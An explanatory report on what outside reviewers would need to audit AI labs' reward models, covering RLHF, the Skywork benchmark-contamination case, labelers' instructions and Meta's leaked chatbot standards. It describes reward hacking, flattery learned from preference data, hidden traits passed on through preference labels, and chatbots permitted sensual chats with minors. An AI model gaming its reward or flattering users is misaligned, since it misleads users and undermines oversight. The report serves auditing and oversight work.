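# What External Reviewers Would Need to Inspect an AI Lab's Reward Model

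## What a reward model is and what outsiders can see of it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an answer a numerical score predicting how people, or another judge, would rate it. AI companies use reward models to train chatbots and other systems built on language models. The system in training, which researchers call the policy, writes answers to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the reward model learns from human judgments, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI said it had used RLHF to train ChatGPT when it announced the chatbot in 2022, and other large labs, including Anthropic and Meta, have used versions of the method.

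Training teaches the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly, so mistakes in the reward model can affect how the finished product behaves. If the reward model scores flattering answers slightly too high, the chatbot will tend to flatter. Users can notice the flattery but can't tell whether it came from the reward model, from earlier training text, or from an instruction the company added afterwards. To find out, a regulator or auditor has to inspect the reward model.

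### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that later labs adapted. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, to write sample answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, which produced a starting model. Labelers then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, with one answer in each pair preferred to the other. These comparisons are called preference data, and OpenAI's covered about 33,000 prompts.

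The team made the reward model from a language model. They removed the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of next word, and trained the model to output one number instead. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion in the largest policy.

A formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores to the preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it step by step. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a judge prefers the first answer is

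$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose the first answer scores 2.0 and the second 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives about 0.82, an 82% chance that a labeler would pick the first answer. Training compares such predictions with what the labelers chose. For each pair, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, it tries to reduce the loss

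$$L = -\log P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$$

If the labeler chose the first answer, the loss is $-\log 0.82$, or about 0.20. If the labeler chose the second, the loss is about 1.70, and the correction to the scores is four and a half times as strong, in the opposite direction. Over many thousands of pairs, these corrections produce a model that can score answers no labeler has seen.

Only differences between scores matter. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same 82%, so a reviewer can't interpret a score of 2.0 without the score of another answer to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues set their zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the labelers' own sample answers averaged zero.

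Even when training goes well, a reward model matches labelers' choices only loosely. In the same work, labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models predicted about 72% of the choices made by labelers whose judgments they had been trained on, and about 70% of those made by other labelers. Reviewers cannot tell from these accuracy figures whether the errors are random or consistently favor, say, longer answers. A consistent bias would affect the policy much more, because random errors tend to cancel out over many answers.

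### From scores to behavior

In the reinforcement learning stage the policy answers new prompts, and the reward model takes the labelers' place. The usual objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. Maximizing the expected score, $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$, moves the policy toward whatever the reward model rates highly. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and the objective subtracts it as a penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimization, in which the policy finds answers that score well without being good. $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps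 the policy closer to the starting model and gives it less room to raise its score.

The reward model's effect on the policy depends heavily on $\beta$. If training reached the exact maximum of this objective, the policy's probability for each answer would be the starting model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Take the two answers from before, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5, and suppose the starting model was equally likely to write either. With $\beta = 1$, the policy would favor the higher-scoring answer by 4.5 to 1, the same 82% as before. With $\beta = 0.5$ the odds would be 20 to 1, and with $\beta = 0.1$ they would be more than three million to one. Real training runs stop short of the exact maximum, but a smaller $\beta$ still shifts the policy further toward higher-scoring answers. The same reward model can therefore change one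 policy slightly and another drastically, and a reviewer who has the scores but not the training settings cannot tell which happened.

Labs also use reward model scores outside reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, the policy generates several answers and the lab trains it further on the best-scoring ones. Ouyang and colleagues also used the scores to choose which version of their imitation-trained model to keep. Other developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs, using what Lambert calls direct alignment algorithms. A reviewer of such a system would have no reward model to inspect, though the preference data would still exist.

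### The reward as a bundle

The 2022 recipe had one reward model. In 2025 and 2026 a large lab's training usually draws on several reward signals, a term for any source of score. The source may be a learned reward model, a program that checks answers, or feedback from users. It may also be a grader, a language model that scores answers on instruction, usually against a written list of criteria known as a rubric. (Lab reports often call graders "generative reward models".)

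*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, describes a "hybrid reward system" and the weaknesses of each part. Fixed rules are precise and easy to interpret, but they cover only what a rule can express. Learned reward models give steady scores efficiently but are more prone to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits superficial patterns instead of getting better at the task. Graders resist this better, but their scores vary more. Zhipu combines all three because no single signal covers correctness, pleasant conversation and skill at particular jobs such as translation or role-play.

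*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, gives more detail. Rules score reasoning and agent tasks by their outcome. For general requests, graders apply "Kimi's internal value criteria", which include helpfulness, the right level of detail and the appearance of the output. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the policy does not overfit to one. In alternating phases of training, a correct answer that exceeds a length budget earns no reward if the policy already solves that problem often enough. On an earlier model, this rule cut output length by 25 to 30% with almost no loss of performance. The rule is separate from the graders, so a reviewer who examined only the graders would not learn why the answers had become shorter.

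DeepSeek has moved furthest from the 2022 recipe. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the lab has dropped the conventional reward model that outputs a single score. Rules and test cases score whatever is easy to verify. The policy itself grades the rest using rubrics, and training improves its judging and answering together. In Moonshot's earlier *Kimi K2* (2025), the model also learned partly from evaluating its own outputs. If a regulator asked for "the reward model", DeepSeek might truthfully answer that no separate one exists. Because the grader changes during training, the regulator would have to ask for particular checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way.

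The bundle can also differ between branches of training. DeepSeek first trained specialist models, each with prompts and reward signals for its own field, and then merged their skills into a single model. According to Lambert, DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten specialists and Moonshot's later Kimi K3 used nine. One finished chatbot may therefore be the product of ten separate rewards, and a reviewer who receives only one of them, even in full, may miss most of what shaped the system.

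User feedback adds judgments that no lab commissioned. In 2023, Lambert warned in his newsletter, Interconnects, that chatbot companies could optimize based on user behavior, such as closing the tab halfway through an answer or requesting a new one, and compared the result to a TikTok feed. OpenAI has since acknowledged using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. A later section examines that episode.

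### What the public receives

Outsiders normally get the finished system, through an app or as a download. They also get a system card, in which the lab reports its tests of the model, and for some systems a statement of intended behavior, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents can be long and informative. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers cybersecurity skills, alignment, the model's welfare and users' experiences with it, all of which concern the model that came out of training.

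The cards give less detail about what went into training. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 has sections on training data and crowd workers, both starting on page 12. Anthropic describes the data there as a "proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. That description is accurate enough for a general reader, but it does not identify the other models or specify whether any of them helped judge Claude's answers.

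Companies usually keep the reward model's weights, the preference data, the rubrics and the rule that combines the scores private. In the same 2023 post on Interconnects, Lambert wrote that the reward model was the only piece of the RLHF pipeline that researchers had never had substantive access to, and he called on OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading lab to let them query one. He suggested that the labs might expect no one to use such access, or might fear that competitors would use it to copy their models. In the November 2026 version of his book, Lambert still notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. Much of what outsiders know about reward models comes from the exceptions, which are mostly open datasets and openly released reward models.

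### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access an auditor might have to an AI system. The same terms apply to reward models with small changes.

Black-box access to a reward model lets a reviewer submit a prompt and an answer and read the score. Black-box access to the chatbot, which is what voluntary outside audits had mostly involved when Casper and colleagues wrote, does not include this. A chatbot's replies show the combined effect of everything in its training, so a reviewer who can only query the chatbot cannot study its reward model separately, even with unlimited queries.

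White-box access adds the weights, the internal activations and the gradients, which show how the score would respond to small changes in the input or the weights. It also lets the reviewer train the model further. With gradients, a reviewer can search systematically for bad answers that score well instead of guessing at them. If the reward comes from a program that checks answers, the equivalent is access to its source code. Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access, and might show a reviewer the probability a grader gave to each possible score, for instance.

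Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, code, documents, the results of internal tests and, for the purposes of a review, the staff who can explain them. Access to the weights does not automatically include it, so a reviewer could have a complete copy of a reward model and still not know who judged the answers or what the lab had told them to look for. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have. A later section covers the dispute over how much more a review needs.

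### Four things to examine

Whatever their level of access, reviewers would want to examine the origin of the data, the instructions given to labelers and graders, the aggregation rules, and the results of probes.

Provenance is the record of who or what produced the judgments and how the lab filtered them. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that preference labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both, so the phrase "human feedback" can mislead. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a grader trained on the median of several leading models' scores for each criterion. Taking the median reduces the effect of one model's errors but not of a bias that most of the models share. To look for such a bias, a reviewer would need to know which models produced the scores.

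Labelers' instructions determine what counts as a good answer. Two labelers can disagree about the same pair of answers just because one's guideline puts helpfulness first and the other's puts caution first, so preference data are hard to interpret without the guideline. For graders, the rubric sets this standard. In Moonshot's case, reviewers would ask for the full text of the "internal value criteria".

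An aggregation rule combines many judgments or several reward signals into the single number used in training. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to write research reports, gives its full rule: half the reward comes from a rubric on the report's content, a fifth from format, a fifth from citations and a tenth from using the search tools enough. If one report scores 0.9 on content and 0.5 on everything else, and another scores 0.6 on content and 1 on everything else, their totals are 0.70 and 0.80. The report with weaker content gets the higher reward, even though every individual score may be fair, and only someone who has the weights can see why.

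A probe is a set of inputs that a reviewer designs and runs through the reward model to find out what it rewards. For example, a reviewer can score the same answer with and without a compliment to the user, and the gap between the two scores shows how much the compliment changes the reward. This requires only black-box access, whereas the other three items require outside-the-box access. Even a small gap can have a large effect in training. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.2 means only a 55% preference for the flattering version, but with $\beta$ at 0.1, the same gap would in the idealized case multiply the odds of flattery by more than seven.

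## Where the preference data came from: open datasets that outsiders checked

In September 2024 the Chinese developer Skywork AI released about 80,000 preference pairs and two reward models it had trained on them. The larger model ranked first on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Because the training data were public, outsiders could inspect them, and they found prompts from the test among them.

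### What Skywork's records list

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists who or what wrote and judged the answers in each of its seven public source datasets. Four of these are from the Magpie family, in which language models write both the prompts and the answers.

| Source | Pairs | Who wrote the answers | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | Llama models | ArmoRM, a reward model |
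| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People and six language models | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Eight language models | People |

By this count, people judged 17% of the 81,973 pairs, but that figure is generous because it includes WildGuardMix, whose labels record whether a prompt is harmful and whether an answer refuses it. Liu and colleagues turned those labels into preferences with their own rule, which ranks refusals above other answers when the prompt is harmful and below them when it is harmless. Only the HelpSteer2 pairs, 9% of the total, are based on people's ratings of how good the answers were.

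Scores from ArmoRM, an open reward model from another team, determined the winner in 73% of the pairs, so Skywork's models learned largely to predict ArmoRM's rankings. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from a small Llama model above those from much larger ones. They suspected a bias and subtracted up to 0.1 from the scores of the weaker models' datasets when deciding which pairs to keep. This changed the mix of pairs, but ArmoRM's scores still determined the winner within each pair. A reviewer would also need ArmoRM's training data to learn whose judgments shaped those scores.

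### The overlap with RewardBench

RewardBench gives a reward model a prompt and two answers, one of which the test's makers have marked as better, and counts how often the model scores that answer higher. People use the result to predict how well the model will do on new prompts.

Overlap between the training and test data can make a test score overstate how well a model will do on new prompts. If a test prompt also appears in the training data with a similar pair of answers, the model can get it right from memory. Suppose a model picks the better answer on 80% of new prompts and on every prompt it has trained on. If a fifth of the test overlaps, it will score 84%, and a reviewer who sees only that score can't tell that four of the points came from memory.

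Nathan Lambert, one of RewardBench's makers, posted the evidence under his username, natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*. His script reports a match when a test prompt and a training prompt share a run of 7 to 13 consecutive words. It found matches for 673 RewardBench prompts, 530 of them in the math and coding parts of the test. Liu and colleagues used the same script and counted 5,402 matching training prompts.

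Most of the overlap came from Magpie Ultra. To make that dataset, its developers gave Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template, and the model generated the user's question itself. Lambert wrote that he would never have expected such a dataset to overlap with a test. He thought Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the test's prompts, which the model then reproduced. Some of RewardBench's prompts also came from Alpaca, a popular training set. Skywork had recorded its source accurately, but the record didn't reveal the overlap because the problem arose at least one step earlier.

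Skywork then released a second version of the data, with 4,957 pairs removed according to Skywork's model card. That agrees with the 445 matching prompts that Liu and colleagues report for the new version (5,402 minus 4,957). These prompts remained because Skywork had cleaned only Magpie Ultra, and they matched 460 of the test's prompts, down from 673. Liu and colleagues thought the scattered matches in the rest of the data were probably harmless.

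They also retrained both models on the cleaned data, and the scores rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger. The scores should have fallen if memorization had been inflating them, so there is no sign that the overlap raised Skywork's scores. Lambert's script compares only prompts, not answers, so a matching pair may teach the model a preference that conflicts with the test's. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs did this. A reviewer who finds overlap in a lab's data should ask for the same retraining before calling the lab's test results inflated.

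Matching requires the text of both datasets, and in a closed lab only the lab has both. Skywork's next release shows how little an outsider can do without the data. In 2025 the company published reward models trained on as many as 40 million pairs, reported large gains on seven benchmarks and kept the data private. Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, tested the models indirectly with JudgeBench, a benchmark that includes 154 knowledge questions telling the model to repeat its answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted that instruction and the repeated letters, which should not affect which answer is correct. Four of Skywork's reward models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The flagship lost 13.6, about 21 questions, and fell below another Skywork model trained on less data. Wang took this as a sign that the flagship had overfitted to the benchmark's format,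 but could not tell whether the cause was copied test questions, a choice of data that happened to suit the benchmark, or something in the base model.

After the first episode, RewardBench flagged models known to have trained on the affected data. Wang also pointed out that this gives developers a perverse incentive to hide their data, since only those that publish it can be flagged. A regulator with the power to see closed data would remove the advantage of hiding it.

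### What the labels reward

Besides overlap, which is a fault in how a lab tests its reward model, the preference judgments themselves can be bad. Nobody can check tens of thousands of pairs by reading them, but two methods summarize the judgments automatically.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of written principles that reproduces the labelers' choices. A language model reads individual pairs of answers and proposes principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each of these to the data, and the program keeps those that most often pick the answer the labelers chose. The team tested about 13,000 pairs from three datasets. In two of them, a principle of choosing the "overly lengthy" answer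 predicted 57 to 58% of choices. In the third dataset, a preference for numbered lists applied to only 12% of pairs but predicted 73% of the choices among them.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, start from the answers instead of from proposed explanations. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model puts each feature into words, and the team keeps the description only if a model using it can predict the feature's values on other pairs. They then estimate how much each feature affects the outcome:

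$$P(y=1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $y=1$ means the first answer won, $z_j$ measures how much more strongly the first answer shows feature $j$ than the second does, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The term $\alpha$ is a constant, and the regression fits the weights $\beta_j$ for the feature and $\gamma$ for length. Including $\ell$ keeps $\beta_j$ from picking up the effect of length when feature $j$ tends to appear in long answers.

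The team applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The worst finding came from LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs involving refusals, they found that the refusals were mostly appropriate and that the winning answers often contained unsafe material. By contrast, among the crowdworkers who judged answers for HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Developers often mix such datasets, and a reward model trained on both would receive contradictory training signals about refusals.

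To test whether the Arena votes mattered, the team trained a reward model on them and ran it on the safety questions of *RewardBench 2*, the successor to the test in the Skywork case. The model chose the right answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The team then swapped winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs that showed the feature most strongly and trained again. Accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the rest of the test. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because changing the suspect labels changed the reward model.

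Other findings need more careful interpretation. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries, answers that stressed sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to be preferred. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as center or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Reading the pairs of answers suggested that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to score environmental advice lower, even when users want it.

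Neither method can prove why a labeler chose an answer, and Findeis and colleagues note that several lists of principles may fit the same choices equally well. This matters less to a reviewer, because a reward model can learn a pattern whether or not any labeler intended it. The bigger worry is that both tools can miss patterns, so a clean result from either is weak evidence that the data are clean. The features that Movva and colleagues found account for about two thirds of what an ordinary reward model can predict beyond chance, and in their comparison Inverse Constitutional AI missed the Arena votes against refusals altogether.

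### Whose judgment it was

Many preference labels come from another company's model. According to Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the labels in Preference 700K, a widely used open collection. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine judges on the same pairs and measured how strongly each judge's choices favored longer answers, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Two sets of expert labels scored 0.30 and 0.32, two sets from non-experts scored 0.37, and GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.38. The differences are small, but they come from the judges alone, since everyone saw the same answers. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found that a biased judge model can also pass on a trait through its choices alone, even when the answers have nothing to do with that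 trait. The records therefore have to name the judging model and its exact version.

The records also have to show whether the lab had permission to use the data. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek of a campaign of more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude, some of which used Claude as a reward model to grade answers against rubrics. If the accusation is true, part of DeepSeek's reward signal came from a competitor that had not agreed to supply it, and DeepSeek would have a strong reason to leave that out of its records.

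A lab's own earlier models can also shape the data. When Liu and colleagues trained on all the adversarial safety pairs in WildGuardMix, their reward model got worse at general questions, so they kept only the pairs that an earlier version of the model had judged correctly. This choice was reasonable, because safety scores improved and general performance barely changed. But it also removed every pair that could have corrected one of the earlier model's mistakes, and someone who saw only the 6,709 remaining pairs would not know that any had been removed.

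User feedback raises the question of consent. Visitors to LMArena know they are comparing chatbots, but Reddit users who upvote a comment are ranking it for other readers and may not know that their votes could end up in a preference dataset. One of the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues studied used Reddit votes this way. The prompts in HelpSteer2 come mostly from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. For data like these, a reviewer needs to see the terms that applied when people gave the feedback and any later requests to withdraw it.

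The remaining question is whether it matters who the labelers were. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did with how often it agreed less. Agreeing more was more common by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the team's grader considered invalid, Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, but Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. The datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and labeling tasks, so these figures can't isolate the effect of who was judging.

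Reviewers can learn more from preference data when each choice is linked to an anonymous labeler ID. Community Alignment includes these IDs, and Movva and colleagues used them to estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, although lists were strongly preferred overall. They also found that some preferences varied by country, gender and politics. A single reward model trained on the pooled choices would learn to favor lists and wouldn't reflect the minority's preference. Without the IDs, a reviewer couldn't tell whether labelers had different preferences or shared the same ones but chose carelessly.

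### What a provenance file should hold

These cases suggest a minimum set of fields. Most apply to each record, and some to a whole batch.

| Field | What it records | How a reviewer checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Source dataset and version, or the model and template that generated it | Find the prompt in the source |
| Answers | Name and version of the model, or a human writer | Compare with generation logs |
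| Judge | Anonymous labeler ID, or the judging model's name, version and prompt | Compare with labeling logs, or rerun the model |
| Original judgment | Ratings, rankings and ties, and the rule that picked the winner | Apply the rule again |
| Labelers | Country, language, expertise and recruitment, by group, and the version of their instructions | Compare with contractors' records |
| Permission | Terms for user data and for other companies' models | Read the terms in force on that date |
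| Filtering | Each rule, counts before and after, and the removed records | Run the filter again |
| Overlap | Tests compared, method and matches | Repeat with a test the lab has not seen |
| Use | Which reward model checkpoints trained on the record | Compare with training logs |

The reviewer, not the lab, should draw the sample of raw records and trace each one back through these fields. If 1% of a file's entries are false, a random sample of 300 will include at least one false entry about 95% of the time, since $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$. Small sources need separate samples. One Magpie dataset contributed only 42 of Skywork's 81,973 pairs, so a random sample of 300 would miss it about 86% of the time.

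Reviewers can find false entries by reading a sample, but not patterns spread across the whole dataset. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) took a real preference dataset and kept only the pairs in which a model told to have a certain trait, such as sycophancy, would favor the winning response. Training on those pairs gave other models the trait, although the records did not visibly express it. The team's detection method searches for the instruction that would best explain all the choices, and it recovered descriptions of the hidden traits. It needs the full dataset and white-box access to some language model, though not necessarily the lab's. Word matching also needs the full text, and it misses paraphrased prompts. A reviewer should therefore be able to run programs over all the data, even if people read only a sample.

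The evidence suggests that preference data alone does not determine what a reward model learns. Liu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same pairs with different loss functions. The Bradley–Terry loss gave a RewardBench score of 93.8, and a loss that treats each answer separately as good or bad gave 87.6. Wang compared two Skywork reward models trained on identical data from different base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and their benchmark scores differed by 6.4 points on average. Reward models also inherit values from their base models, which a later section examines. The provenance file should therefore name the base model, the loss function and the training settings. Even a complete file can only help a reviewer decide where to look for a fault. To find out whether the reward model learned that fault, the reviewer has to score answers with the model itself.

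## What labelers and graders are told: InstructGPT's instructions and Meta's leaked standards

Preference data are hard to interpret without the labelers' instructions, which labs rarely publish. Two sets are public in enough detail to study. OpenAI released some of its instructions with the InstructGPT models (Ouyang et al., 2022). In 2025 Reuters obtained the rules that Meta's staff and contractors used for its chatbots.

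OpenAI published its labeling instructions voluntarily, but a reviewer could still have mistaken them for the ones used to produce the training data. They were for testing the finished models, and the labelers who produced the training data had worked under different priorities.

### How OpenAI chose its labelers

OpenAI hired its labelers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. In a screening test, applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI's researchers compared the results with their own. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and a score of 6 on the written replies, but made the final choice subjectively.

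A test like this favors people who already judge answers as the researchers do, so the lab's views influence the labels before anyone reads an instruction. The test did not obviously make labelers more consistent with one another. Screened labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with 77% for a second group that OpenAI hired from the same companies without screening.

Labelers' own impressions are a poor guide to consistency. Nineteen of them answered an anonymous survey, and all 19 agreed that the instructions made their task clear, even though labelers disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. The disagreement would be hard to find in the training data, because to save money OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons. A reviewer would have to ask for a batch that several people had labeled independently. (The next section covers how labs merge the judgments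 of labelers who disagree.)

The written instructions were also incomplete. OpenAI revised them during the project, and researchers answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. At one stage labelers had to mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the text, and asked about specific faults instead, such as insulting a protected group. To interpret a label, a reviewer would need the instructions in force when it was made and the researchers' replies in the chat room.

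OpenAI still disclosed more than was usual in research. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) examined a random sample of 200 machine learning papers from 2013 to 2018, in fields such as medicine, ecology and the social sciences. Forty-five appeared to have collected new human labels. Of these, 22 gave no information about the labelers' instructions, 31 gave none about pay and 38 gave none about training. The survey is old and covered scientific applications, not chatbots, but it shows how little researchers once expected one another to report.

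### The change of priority

OpenAI's published instructions tell labelers to judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful and harmless, and give examples of each. For instance, a helpful answer addresses the question the user meant to ask, and a truthful one corrects a false premise instead of going along with it. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness come before helpfulness. Labelers should prefer a less truthful or less harmless answer only if it is much more helpful, only slightly worse in that respect, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. These rules are specific enough for a reviewer to apply them to a pair of answers and compare the result with the label.

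OpenAI's code repository describes the instructions printed in the InstructGPT paper as the ones for final evaluations. For the labels that trained the reward model, OpenAI had told labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues say this in the paper. They explain that putting harmlessness first would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they had not yet worked out how to do this without also making it refuse innocent ones.

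Suppose a user asks how to stop taking a prescribed drug. One answer gives a complete schedule for reducing the dose, and the other warns that stopping can be dangerous and suggests calling a doctor. A labeler following the published rules would probably choose the warning, since this is medical advice, but one who put helpfulness first would probably choose the schedule. A reviewer with only the published rules would expect the reward model to score the warning higher, and could easily be wrong.

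The finished models behaved much as one would expect from the training priority. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that they usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. This evidence is only suggestive, because the team did not train a second reward model with the priorities reversed. They noted that the effect of different instructions needed more study.

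InstructGPT tended to hedge even on simple questions. When someone asked what would happen if a cannonball hit a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging came from another instruction, which told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", or admitting uncertainty. They thought labelers had favored hedged answers and the reward model had learned to score them highly. The instruction was sensible, so a reviewer who read it without seeing any scores would probably not have objected.

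### Meta's Content Risk Standards

In August 2025, Reuters made public Meta's internal rules, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Global News carried the report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. The document ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behavior when building and training Meta's generative AI products. It applied to the company's assistant, Meta AI, and to chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

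Meta's leaked standards allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and comment on a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. A chatbot could write a false story about a living person if it added a disclaimer. The standards banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people based on protected characteristics, so a chatbot could argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. OpenAI's published instructions treat such statements as harmful.

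Meta's document described acceptable outputs, which it said were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". If a flirtatious reply to a child and a polite change of subject are both acceptable, labelers need some other basis for choosing between them. A labeler told to favor the more engaging answer might choose the flirtatious one, and the reward model would learn from that choice. Reuters did not establish whether anything like this happened at Meta. To find out, a reviewer would need the guidelines for ranking acceptable answers and the labels.

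Meta confirmed the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policies, which prohibited sexualizing children. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently and said it had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about. The company declined to share the updated document.

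Senator Hawley (2025), who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, announced an investigation on August 15. His letter asked Meta for every draft and final version of the standards, a list of the products they governed, the guidelines for evaluators, and records of who changed the rules, when and why. A reviewer could reuse much of this list to find out what Meta told its contractors. Hawley did not ask for preference labels or reward model scores, which a reviewer would also need to find out what the models learned from those instructions.

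Another senator, Markey, called the document's approval inexplicable and again urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots. According to Fox News, Meta missed Hawley's first deadline, citing a technical issue, and later began handing over documents. The Federal Trade Commission opened its own inquiry into companion chatbots from Meta and several competitors.

The corrected rules also became public through a leak. Business Insider obtained the revised guidelines for contractors, and Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* summarizes them. The guidelines prohibit romantic roleplay if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one.

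### What a routine review would have caught

If the passages contradicted Meta's own policies, as Stone said, a reviewer could have found the problem by reading both documents, without access to any model or label. At two minutes a page, 200 pages take less than seven hours. Several readers would be safer than one. At least four people on Geiger's team checked each paper, and before discussing their answers, they all agreed about the labelers' instructions for only 47.5% of papers. Most disagreements arose because someone had found a passage that others missed.

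It is harder to say how much earlier a review would have found the passages, because Meta has not published the document's history. But court records show that some employees were worried about the chatbots long before the leak. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026; full text on LexisNexis) describes internal documents from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, including warnings from safety staff that the companion chatbots were capable of sexual interactions. In January 2024 Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that portrayed minors, and the head of global safety agreed. In March an employee wrote that staff had pushed for parental controls but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg.

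Meta says the attorney general chose the documents selectively. Stone argued that they show Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating romantic chatbots with underage personas. In January 2026 the company removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it could build a new version.

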